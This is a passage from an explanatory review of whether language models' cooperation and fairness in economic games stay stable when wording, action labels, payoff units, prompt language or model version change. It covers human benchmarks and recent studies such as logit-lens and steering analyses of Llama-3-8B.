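# How stable cooperation and fairness are in language models when wording, persona, language or model version changes

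## The games, the measures and what counts as instability

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Since about 2023, researchers have had them play the simple games that economists and psychologists use to study cooperation and fairness in people. The prompt (the text that the model receives) describes the game and its stated payoffs, which are the points, money or penalties attached to each outcome, and the model answers with a choice. Models often cooperate or share even when the stated payoffs favour a selfish choice, and at first sight they seem to follow the same social norms as people.

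Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. A cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit both players or the group. A single model can also behave differently when an experimenter rewords the options, restates the payoffs in another unit, assigns the model a character, translates the prompt or moves to a newer release. Some of these shifts are reasonable and others are hard to justify, and telling them apart requires a little game theory.

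### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Affonso's prompts use the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. In each cell below, your own points come first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you earn 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you earn 1 point by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting earns more points in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy. But the other player faces the same payoffs, and if you both reason this way, you each earn 1 point when you could each have earned 3 by cooperating.

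Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could gain two points by defecting alone.

The four payoffs are conventionally labelled T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker's" payoff (0). Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, give the usual definition of the game as T > R > P > S. They add a second condition, 2R > T + S, under which mutual cooperation yields the largest joint total (here 6 points against 5). They treat these numbers as material payoffs and make no claim about what the players value overall. Defecting is always better for a player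 who cares only about its own points, but a player who valued each of the partner's points at more than two-thirds of one of its own would do better, by its own standard, to cooperate whatever the partner did.

Repeating the game changes the incentives, because defecting now can lead the partner to defect later. Two purely selfish players could each cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good. After every round, there is a probability p of another round. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − p) points. Defecting at once earns 5 points and then 1 per round, for an expected total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperating earns at least as much when p is one half or more, so even selfish players can then sustain cooperation with these payoffs.

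A known last round undoes this, by an argument called backward induction. In round 10 of 10, there are no later rounds to consider, so a selfish player defects. Both players can work this out in advance, so they know that nothing they do in round 9 will change round 10, and they defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Affonso's prompts state the number of rounds, ten in most games, so the argument applies to those games.

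People do not play like this. In the human studies that Affonso cites, cooperation falls as the end approaches, but 10 to 20% of players still cooperate in the final round. The argument also requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish and will reason back from the last round to the first. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player has some doubt about this, a selfish player can gain by building a reputation for cooperation and exploiting it near the end. Self-interest can therefore explain cooperation in early rounds much more easily than cooperation in a round that both players know is the last.

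### Public goods, dictator and ultimatum games

A public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Each player has an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all the players. If four players have 20 tokens each and the pot is multiplied by 1.6, each contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to its contributor and 1.6 to the group as a whole. A selfish player does best by contributing nothing, but if all four do that, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of the 32 they would each get if everyone contributed everything.

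In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cares only about money keeps it all.

The ultimatum game gives the second player a veto. The first player, or proposer, offers a split, and if the responder rejects it both get nothing. As Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, point out, a responder who turns down an 80/20 split has deliberately chosen nothing over 20% of the money. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected this would offer the smallest amount possible. (This is backward induction again, over two steps.)

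The veto also makes an offer harder to interpret. Suppose a proposer believes that responders always accept 40% and reject 10% half the time. Offering 40% then leaves the proposer with 60% of the money, while offering 10% leaves an average of 45%. A fairly generous offer can therefore come from a desire to be fair or from fear of rejection. Fear of rejection can't explain a gift in the dictator game, so researchers often run the two games together.

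### How people play

Averages from human players help readers judge the size of later figures. Each of these games has at least one meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. Sally (1995) pooled 37 studies of the prisoner's dilemma, Zelmer (2003) pooled studies of public goods games, and Engel (2011) pooled studies of dictator games. For the ultimatum game, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers.

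| Game | Measure | Human average | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation rate | 47.4% (studies range from 5% to 96.9%) | Sally |
| Public goods game | Share of endowment contributed | 37.7% | Zelmer |
| Dictator game | Share of endowment given | 28.3% (64% of dictators give something) | Engel |
| Ultimatum game | Share offered | 40% (responders reject 16% of offers) | Oosterbeek and colleagues |

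The prisoner's dilemma figure needs the most care, as the very wide range suggests. Affonso uses another number, a mean of about 37% for one-shot games (played only once), and credits it to Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), which studies 96 prisoner's dilemma experiments with more than 3,500 participants. That number is doubtful as an average, because Gächter and colleagues reprint a regression of Mengel's in which 0.370 is the constant. The constant is the cooperation rate the equation gives when its three payoff indices all equal zero, and no real prisoner's dilemma has such payoffs.

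The equation can still be used with the actual payoffs. Its three indices are risk, (P − S)/P, which measures what a cooperator loses against a defector; temptation, (T − R)/T, which measures the gain from defecting against a cooperator; and efficiency, (R − P)/R, which measures what the two players gain by cooperating together. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the indices are 1, 0.4 and 0.67, and the equation gives a cooperation rate of about 31%. Gächter and colleagues also refitted it on the 36 games, out of 73, that meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, and this version gives about 26%. A rate between a quarter and a third is probably the fairest human benchmark for one-shot play with these payoffs, but it is rough, because the first fit explains only about a third of the variation between games and the second about a sixth.

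People's behaviour in these games also changes with details of the set-up. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, reports that Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analysed Engel's data and found the results robust with one important exception: dictators give less when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player, an effect Engel had reported as not significant. A model that gives 28% in one version of the game and less in another should not be considered faulty for that, since people do the same.

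### Norms and stated payoffs

Phelps and Russell read human cooperation in these games as a sign of how strongly social norms shape behaviour. A choice is norm-driven in this sense if it fits a learned social rule, such as sharing equally, when the stated payoffs favour another choice.

Language models learn during training, which Phelps and Russell describe in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of human writing to predict what normally comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which comes later, human labellers judge the model's answers, and the developer uses their judgements to make its output socially acceptable. Human writing contains many passages in which decent people share with a partner and stay loyal to them, and labellers may well prefer answers that show the same behaviour. A prompt about two players and a joint reward could then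 produce a cooperative answer that depends very little on the numbers in the prompt.

A single choice is not enough to establish why a model made it. A model that cooperates in the first of ten rounds may be applying a rule about cooperation, giving weight to its partner's points, or acting as a selfish player would to earn more points in later rounds. It may also have misread the payoffs or have a habit of picking whichever option comes first. Defection is no easier to interpret. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks along with its standard solution, so a model that defects may be working through the payoffs or reproducing a familiar answer.

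Testing whether a model tracks payoffs, applies a fixed rule or reacts to wording takes several prompts that differ in a controlled way. An experimenter can keep the words fixed and change the payoffs until cooperation becomes the better choice even for a selfish player. A model should respond to this change if it tracks payoffs, but not if it applies a fixed rule. The experimenter can also keep the payoffs fixed and change the words. People partly track payoffs and partly follow a fixed rule. Gächter and colleagues had participants play a series of one-shot games with varied payoffs, options neutrally labeled A and B, and no feedback until the end. In their main study, with students and online workers, cooperation fell as the temptation to defect rose and increased with the gains from mutual cooperation. Yet many participants cooperated even when defection always paid them more, including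 65% in one game of the first study.

Psychologists face a version of this problem when they use games to measure how prosocial a person is. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, note that most earlier work relied on a single version of a game. They had participants play many trials with different payoffs and compared the combined result with behaviour such as donating. They wanted to measure a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, and a single choice is weak evidence of a disposition in people too.

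In Affonso's large experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, still cooperates in 56.9% of final rounds, but the reason remains unclear. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for this model, which mentions fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning. He also concedes that his design cannot rule out that the model is simply not inclined to apply backward induction here. In that case, a prompt that spells out the backward induction argument might be enough to end the cooperation.

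### Three kinds of change

When behaviour shifts between two prompts, what the shift means depends on what the experimenter altered.

Some changes to a game should not affect how a model plays it. Examples are writing a prize as 100 cents instead of 1 dollar, presenting the payoffs in a table instead of sentences, and labelling the options J and F instead of Q and X. These changes give the player no information about the partner, the stakes or the situation, and utility theory has a theorem to that effect for payoff units. A test that makes such a change is called an invariance test. The predicted change in behaviour is zero, so any real shift counts against the model without further argument about what a good player would have done.

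Other changes carry social information. The prompt may describe the players as old friends, give the partner a record of cheating, or warn that defection would betray a promise. These details leave the payoffs unchanged but give a sensible person some reason to act differently. If a model cooperates more with friends than with business rivals, that may be a reasonable response to the situation. Judging whether the response is too large or in the wrong direction requires a standard of appropriate behaviour, and people disagree about such standards.

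Changing the persona (a line or profile in the prompt that specifies what kind of agent the model should be) changes the agent playing the game. So does changing the model version. A version is a fixed release, and a product can switch to a new one without changing its name. A model that defects when instructed to be ruthless is following its instructions, and two releases with different training are different agents that need not behave alike. These shifts can matter a great deal to a company that relies on the agent's behaviour, but they do not show that either agent is inconsistent.

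Only a failed invariance test shows a fault by itself, but it is not always clear which changes should be irrelevant. Swapping J for F is neutral, but swapping J for "Cooperate" introduces a word with moral weight. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand is harmless for abstract points but raises the stakes for dollars. Translation should leave a game unchanged, but the language may also suggest where the players live and what people there expect of one another. In such cases, the experimenter has to argue that the change was irrelevant before calling the result a failure.

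Choices can also differ by chance. Models usually pick each piece of text at random from a set of likely continuations, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, so the same prompt can produce different choices. With 100 independent choices per prompt and a true cooperation rate of 50%, two identical prompts will differ by up to about 14 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. A smaller gap in a test of that size is not evidence of instability. Successive rounds of one game are not independent, which makes the real margin wider.

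### What a cooperation rate pools

Most studies summarise behaviour as a single cooperation rate, though its definition varies slightly. In games where players choose an amount rather than yes or no, such as public goods games, researchers commonly use the share of the endowment that players contribute. *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, which documents a meta-analysis covering 1956 to 2017, uses this measure. A larger problem is that in repeated games the rate combines the opening move, the response to the partner and the behaviour at the end.

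The cooperation rate of any player that responds to its partner depends partly on the partner. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, cooperates 100% of the time over ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates and 10% of the time with one who always defects. In Affonso's experiment, nine frontier models played only against pre-programmed strategies, while the other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played against one another. A gap in cooperation between the two groups may be partly due to this difference in opponents.

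Affonso reports the components separately, which reveals differences that a single cooperation rate can hide. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in 71.5% of decisions overall and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 56.2%, a gap of about 15 points. Both usually open with cooperation and respond to a partner in broadly similar ways. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates 92.8% of the time after the partner has cooperated and 4.5% after a defection, compared with 77.5% and 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. In the last round, however, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates 56.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro never does. This difference would matter far more than the overall gap to someone choosing an agent for a dealing with a fixed end date.

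Averages can also hide failures of invariance. Affonso draws the action labels at random from six pairs of neutral letters and shuffles the order of the options, so that any bias towards a letter or a position cancels out over many trials. This is good practice for estimating an average, but we cannot tell from the average how strong the bias was. Under this procedure, a model that always chose the first option, whatever the payoffs, would have a cooperation rate of about 50%, slightly above Sally's average for people. Detecting such a bias requires breaking the results down by label and position, or deliberately varying the wording and comparing the results.

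## Wording and action labels

Early work on wording kept a game's payoffs fixed and changed the story around them. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, each set in several social situations, such as a summit between heads of state or a chat between friends. GPT-3.5 responded mostly to the situation, LLaMa-2 to both the situation and the payoffs, and GPT-4 mostly to the payoffs, though it told the games apart only coarsely. These models are long out of date. Diplomats and friends also have different reasons to trust each other, so a player could reasonably treat them differently. More recent experiments change smaller parts of the prompt, which makes the results easier to interpret.

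### Five versions of one game

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) wrote five versions of the prisoner's dilemma, each with less of the familiar wording than the one before. They tested four open models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B (the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters). Two copies of a model played each other for 50 rounds, with the history of play in the prompt. Each copy had a standing instruction to act as a rational agent and maximise its own total payoff. The copies answered with a single word. When they reasoned step by step first, the larger models cooperated much less.

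The full prompt names the game, offers the options Cooperate and Defect, shows the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and hints that the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. The next version drops the hint. Another also drops the name and calls the game a two-player decision task. The next change doubles each payoff and adds one, giving 11, 7, 3 and 1, which doesn't change the equilibrium. The final version replaces the words Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The table gives the average cooperation rate of one of the two players.

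| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hint removed | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Name also removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Labels changed to Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperate nearly all the time when the options are labeled Cooperate and Defect. The hint, the name and the payoff values have little or no effect on their choices. When the options are labeled Circle and Square, their cooperation rates fall to between 36% and 52%.

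The size of the drop is less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure for the reworded prompts comes from three to five runs, and the runs with neutral labels varied widely, so the order of the three models in the last row means little. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also ran each prompt once with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely word instead of drawing at random. Qwen2.5-72B then cooperated in every round even with the labels Circle and Square, and Llama-3-70B in 74% of rounds, while Qwen2.5-32B fell to 8%. So the labels clearly matter, but at least one of the three models can still cooperate fully when they are neutral.

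Llama-3-8B, by contrast, almost always defects when the prompt names the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperates in about half of its decisions when the same payoffs appear without the name. That cooperation rate varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the model defects because it recognises the game, rather than working out the answer from the payoffs. This fits the earlier warning that a defecting model may be reproducing a textbook answer.

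They also describe full cooperation as a complete failure to play the equilibrium. That is correct for a single round, but they tell the models that there will be many rounds without giving a number. Without a known last round, even selfish players can sustain cooperation, so the larger models' behaviour is compatible with the instruction to maximise their own payoff. Like a selfish player, these models also defect when paired with Llama-3-8B, which defects. But the payoffs cannot explain why they cooperate so much less when the options are called Circle and Square.

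### Random games with neutral labels

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random whole-number payoffs to test whether these results depend on one famous game. All use the neutral description and the labels Circle and Square. Six are social dilemmas with the same conflict of interest as the prisoner's dilemma. In these six games, the three larger models cooperated 0 to 39% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B never exceeded 1%. Llama-3-8B cooperated in 95% of its decisions in one dilemma, 31% in another and almost none in the other four.

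These low rates are weaker evidence about labels than they first appear, because the payoffs changed along with the words. In one of the dilemmas, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the players' payoffs from 5 and 6 to 6 and 7, whereas in the traditional game it triples them. In four of the six dilemmas, cooperation also requires one player to choose Circle and the other Square, which is harder to settle on than a matching pair. Both Llama models cooperated most in the two dilemmas where the cooperative choices match. The last step of the five-prompt comparison is a better test because it changes only the labels.

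Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compare how often each player used each action with the frequencies in the nearest equilibrium, across the full set of 48 games without familiar wording. Their distance measure is 0 for an exact match and 2 when both players cooperate throughout a prisoner's dilemma. Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of the games, Qwen2.5-32B in 17%, Llama-3-8B in 8% and Llama-3-70B in none. No model came near the equilibrium in any of the 12 games where the only equilibrium requires randomising between the two actions.

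Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that a "word-triggered circuit rather than missing competence" keeps these models from equilibrium play. Their own results from random games make it hard to accept that the models have this competence. The models still did not play skillfully when the loaded words were removed, and Llama-3-70B, which cooperated perfectly in the named game, was the worst of the four at finding an equilibrium in the neutral games.

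### Reading the intermediate layers

The same experiments include a search for the source of the cooperation inside the models. These models pass text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3-8B and 80 in Llama-3-70B. At each position in the text, they keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into a probability for each possible next word.

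A technique called the logit lens applies this final step early, converting the residual stream after, say, layer 20 into probabilities as though the model had to answer at that point. Repeating this for every layer shows how the leading answer changes from layer to layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked only at the probabilities of the two action words and rescaled them to add up to 100%.

In all 50 prompts, both players had defected in every earlier round. In Llama-3-8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, the readout for Cooperate stays below that for Defect through layer 23. It then rises steeply, peaks at 95% at layer 30 and drops to 39% at the last layer. The last layer gives the model's actual output, so the model is still more likely to defect. In Llama-3-70B, the readout for Cooperate climbs to 97% at layer 77 and ends at 82%. In Qwen2.5-72B, it dips to 13% in the middle layers, then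 jumps to 97% and ends at 59%.

The late rise depends on vocabulary, at least in Llama-3-8B. It appears in all four versions of the game that use the labels Cooperate and Defect, but not when the labels are Circle and Square. It is also missing from all six random games that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined with the lens.

The paper also argues that all three models have this push towards cooperation, and that the size of the correction at the end determines whether a model plays the equilibrium. As support, it compares the ranking of the three final readouts with the models' behaviour when they reason step by step, which is the format of the prompts used here. The comparison doesn't support the argument, because the paper counts Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative in that format when its distance from equilibrium is 0.00, which by the paper's own definition means almost constant defection.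 Llama-3-70B therefore had the highest final readout for cooperation but defected most reliably.

The readouts also do not track changes in Llama-3-8B's own play. Its final probability of cooperating stays between 36% and 39% in all four versions with the usual labels, yet its cooperation rate in actual games ranges from 2% to 100% across them. Some of this gap may arise because the lens prompts contain invented histories of constant defection and lack the formatting that a chat model normally receives. But the readouts also failed to match play in the random games, where the model almost always cooperated in one dilemma without any late rise. With neutral labels, the shape of the curve depended on which label the prompt listed first, regardless of the game. The words do cause the late rise, but it predicts the model's behavior poorly.

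### Controlling the choice in the small model

The lens shows only what accompanies a choice, so testing what causes it requires an intervention. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos calculated the average difference between Llama-3-8B's residual streams at layer 22 on two contrasting sets of prompts. This difference defines a direction in the space of possible residual streams, and an experimenter can change a residual stream's position along that direction while leaving everything else alone.

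They set the position to 20 fixed values between −30 and +30, at one layer and only at the last point in the prompt. The probability of cooperating increased with every step, from 0% at the lowest value to 92.5% at the highest, and the model's text stayed fluent. In another test, they added the direction at three layers and at every point in the prompt. This also shifted the choice both toward and away from cooperation, but large amounts made the model repeat itself.

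Individual parts of the network had much less influence. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos switched off the five attention heads, which carry information from one point in the text to another, that focused most on the opponent's past moves. This shifted the probability of cooperating by only four percentage points. To check that the method worked, they switched off all 32 heads in layer 10, which shifted the probability by 22 points.

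The intervention is good evidence that this direction can control the small model's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but the direction may not represent cooperation. In a stag hunt, two players earn 4 points each by hunting stag together and 3 each by hunting hare, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Stag is the cooperative choice, but pushing the model in the supposedly cooperative direction made it choose Hare more often. In two other games, the direction gave no gradual control.

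The extraction also failed to reproduce the original direction when it was repeated on three new samples of prompts. The three new directions were nearly identical to one another but at right angles to the original. Fixing the position along the re-extracted direction had little effect, and cooperation never rose above 51% at the highest setting. Another team could use the saved direction, but could not count on finding it by following the same steps.

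All these causal tests use Llama-3-8B, the only one of the four models that defects in the named game. The lens readings from the larger models look similar in some respects, but nobody has shown that a single direction controls their choices or explains why they cooperate.

### Does alignment training create the tendency?

Cooperative answers could come from pre-training on human writing or from later feedback by human labellers, the two training stages that Phelps and Russell describe. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared Llama-3-8B with its base version, which has the same architecture but has only been pre-trained.

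The push towards cooperation is stronger in the base model than after later training, which suggests that later training did not create it. In the base model, the readout for Cooperate passes 60% by layer 13, reaches about 99% around layer 27 and stays high to the end. In this pair of models, later training made cooperation less likely. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest, as an interpretation rather than a measured result, that the tendency comes from the largely cooperative tone of human writing.

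The comparison counts against the view that cooperative answers come only from labellers' approval, but it is narrow. It covers one pair of models and uses the lens instead of complete games. It also relies on an earlier batch of prompts, on which the trained model's readout peaked at about 80% instead of 95%. Cooperate is the first option in these prompts, so a base model that favours the first of two words would produce a similar result. The finding may not extend to the larger models, where later training could have strengthened the tendency to cooperate.

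### Stories, numbers and bare tables

Labels are a small part of most prompts, and Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied much more of the presentation in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 scenarios based on a database of AI risks, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state faces the same choice. The story ranks the four outcomes in words, without payoff numbers.

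The study measured how often models played a Nash equilibrium and how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. A model cannot do both in the prisoner's dilemma. The two also conflict in Chicken, where each player hopes the other will back down and both get the worst outcome if neither does. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play in these two games by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over 14 models, and reduced choices that maximize the total payoff by 10.6 points.

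These averages combine very different results across models. Socially best choices fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They barely changed in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more cooperative. Different starting points explain some of this variation. Without numbers, Gemini 3 Pro made the socially best choice in only 9% of the prisoner's dilemmas and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%, so neither rate could fall much in that game.

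Defection is the dominant strategy in a prisoner's dilemma whenever the outcomes are ranked in the right order, and the stories already supply that ranking. Adding numbers should therefore not change the choice of a player who has understood the story. Some models may fail to work out the ranking from prose, or numbers may prompt them to calculate their own payoff and set other concerns aside. Cobben and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models and found that talk of maximising one's own payoff was 27 percentage points less common before socially best outcomes than before worse ones. This fits the second explanation, but it is only an association, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its choice.

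Cobben and colleagues also removed the story from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas. Given only the payoffs, the models played the equilibrium 91% of the time on average. The story contains information that the payoff table lacks, so this is not an invariance test. An arms race, for example, can kill people who are not players in the game. A model that limits weapons in the story and defects for points may therefore have good reasons for both choices. Still, defection rates from bare tables are a poor basis for predicting how a model will act when the same incentives appear in a realistic situation.

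The order of the options matters too. In coordination games, two players succeed by choosing the same option without communicating. With explicit payoffs and a fixed order, the models succeeded 85% of the time. Shuffling the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Choosing the first option is a sensible way to match a partner who sees the same list, so the drop shows that the models relied on order but doesn't show that this was a mistake.

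### Moral language and the record of past moves

A prompt can also describe the choices in openly moral terms. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the traditional payoffs, and ran each condition 30 times. Their standard prompt names the game and uses the words Cooperate and Defect. In the moralised prompt, they left out the name and had the player choose between cooperating fairly with another person and exploiting them for personal gain. In both prompts, they told the player to maximise its total points.

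| Model | Change in cooperation with moral wording | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 points | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 points | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 points | No |

Only GPT-5.2 shows a large effect from moral wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier position paper on the same game, calls higher cooperation under moral wording the most consistent pattern among its instruction changes. That statement describes GPT-5.2, the paper's main model, but results from the other three models give it little support. The moralised prompt omits the name of the game, presents the other player as a person and gives defection a negative label, so the experiment cannot show which of these changes made GPT-5.2 more cooperative.

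Ye and colleagues tried another description that presents cooperation as safer but vulnerable, and defection as riskier with a potentially higher reward. This wording is misleading because a defector always gets at least 1 point in a round, while a cooperator can get nothing. Compared with the standard prompt, cooperation rose by 3.3 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 6.7 in DeepSeek V3.2. The changes in the other two models were not statistically significant. These shifts could reflect trust in a false description as much as sensitivity to style.

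Ye and colleagues' test of memory format is much easier to interpret. In their repeated games, the prompt includes a record of earlier rounds, presented either as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The statistics can be worked out from the record, so all four formats contain the same information and cooperation should not change between them. GPT-5.2 cooperated 6.2 percentage points less when sentences replaced a plain table. The other three models showed no statistically significant differences, although the largest gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 13.8 points, and a real effect there may have been too variable to detect. GPT-5.2 fails this invariance test, but the change was small compared with its response to a reformatted persona in the same experiments.

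### One vote described in two ways

The largest wording effect comes from a vote between two options, A and B. Anyone who votes for A survives, and anyone who votes for B dies unless enough other people also vote for B. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families, giving each model every prompt 20 times.

One prompt describes the vote from the individual's point of view: you will survive if you choose A, but you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of people choose it. The other describes the results for the group: if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first prompt and 68.8% of answers to the second.

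All 11 families chose B more often under the group description than under the individual one, but the size of the increase varied widely. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%. Claude models never chose B under the individual description and chose it in every valid answer under the group description, though at least a quarter of their answers to each prompt were refusals or unusable. Wang and Zhang used a low temperature, so a model's 20 answers to one prompt are likely to be nearly identical. The consistency across models is therefore more impressive than the total of 3,280 answers.

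The two descriptions are almost equivalent. The group version omits the opening statement that every living human must choose, as well as what happens if the vote splits exactly in half, and readers have to infer that A voters always survive. A careful reader would still see that A guarantees survival in both versions, and an exact tie among all living humans is extremely unlikely, so these differences do little to justify reversing the answer.

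Wang and Zhang describe B as the cooperative choice, which is more questionable because everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, and choosing B helps others only if enough people do it. A caring voter could reasonably choose either, depending on what they expect others to do. The experiment is strong evidence that wording can reverse a model's answer, but the 64.5 points do not measure a change from selfishness to concern for others.

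### Where wording changes little

Some models are much steadier when the wording changes. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied language models in a public goods game, where free riders keep their money and benefit from what others contribute. Rewriting the instructions as a narrative barely changed Llama-3.3-70B's behaviour but reduced the share of free riders in OpenAI's o1-mini from 69% to 46%. Cobben and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B, among other models, was also largely unaffected by added payoff numbers, so its steadiness is not limited to one game.

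Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of its decisions in Affonso's study, even though the prompts used neutral letters instead of words like Cooperate. This limits how far the results from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos apply to newer systems. Claude Opus 4.6 may still be sensitive to labels, though, and its rate might be higher or lower with the familiar words. Only a comparison between prompts can show whether its cooperation is stable across wordings.

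### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

People also respond to a game's name. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), American students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the Community Game or the Wall Street Game, with identical payoffs. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game. Predictions by people who knew the students did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. The name also had a large effect in a second experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors.

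The human result suggests that not every response to a label is a defect. Players can infer from a name what behaviour others are likely to expect, and in a repeated game it makes sense to cooperate with someone who will probably cooperate in return. Two copies of Llama-3-70B that both see an option called Cooperate have a similar clue about each other's choice. This reasoning does not justify GPT-5.2's reaction to memory format, because writing the same history in sentences adds no information about the partner.

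The wording that affects cooperation may also differ between people and models. When Liberman and colleagues changed only the name of the game, people's first-round cooperation shifted by about 33 percentage points. In the three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested, removing the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" made almost no difference, while changing the action labels cut cooperation by roughly 40 to 65 points. An experimenter who relies on human intuition to choose neutral wording could easily keep words that affect models.

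## Payoff units and the language of the prompt

In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's comparison of five prompts, rescaling the payoffs roughly doubled Llama-3-8B's cooperation rate without changing the game's incentives. The model's behavior therefore appears not to be invariant to payoff scale, but the evidence comes from a few runs of one small model.

### Why the size of the numbers should not matter

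In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of invariance on a much larger scale. Their prisoner's dilemma is a criminal interrogation in which each player chooses Option A or Option B and tries to keep its own penalty low. Each player gets a penalty of 6 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 10. Option A is therefore defection and Option B is cooperation.

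Han and colleagues then multiplied all the penalties by the same positive number, called the payoff scale. The table shows one player's penalties at three of these scales.

| Payoff scale | If the other chooses A | If the other chooses B | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 for A, 0.1 for B | 0 for A, 0.02 for B | A in both cases |
| 1 | 6 for A, 10 for B | 0 for A, 2 for B | A in both cases |
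| 1000 | 6,000 for A, 10,000 for B | 0 for A, 2,000 for B | A in both cases |

Choosing A instead of B saves a player four times the scale if the other chooses A, and twice the scale if the other chooses B. Both savings are positive at every scale, so A remains the better reply and mutual defection remains the only Nash equilibrium. In any game, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number multiplies every difference between options by that number, so it can't turn a gain into a loss. This is also true of average payoffs, so equilibria in which players choose at random don't change either.

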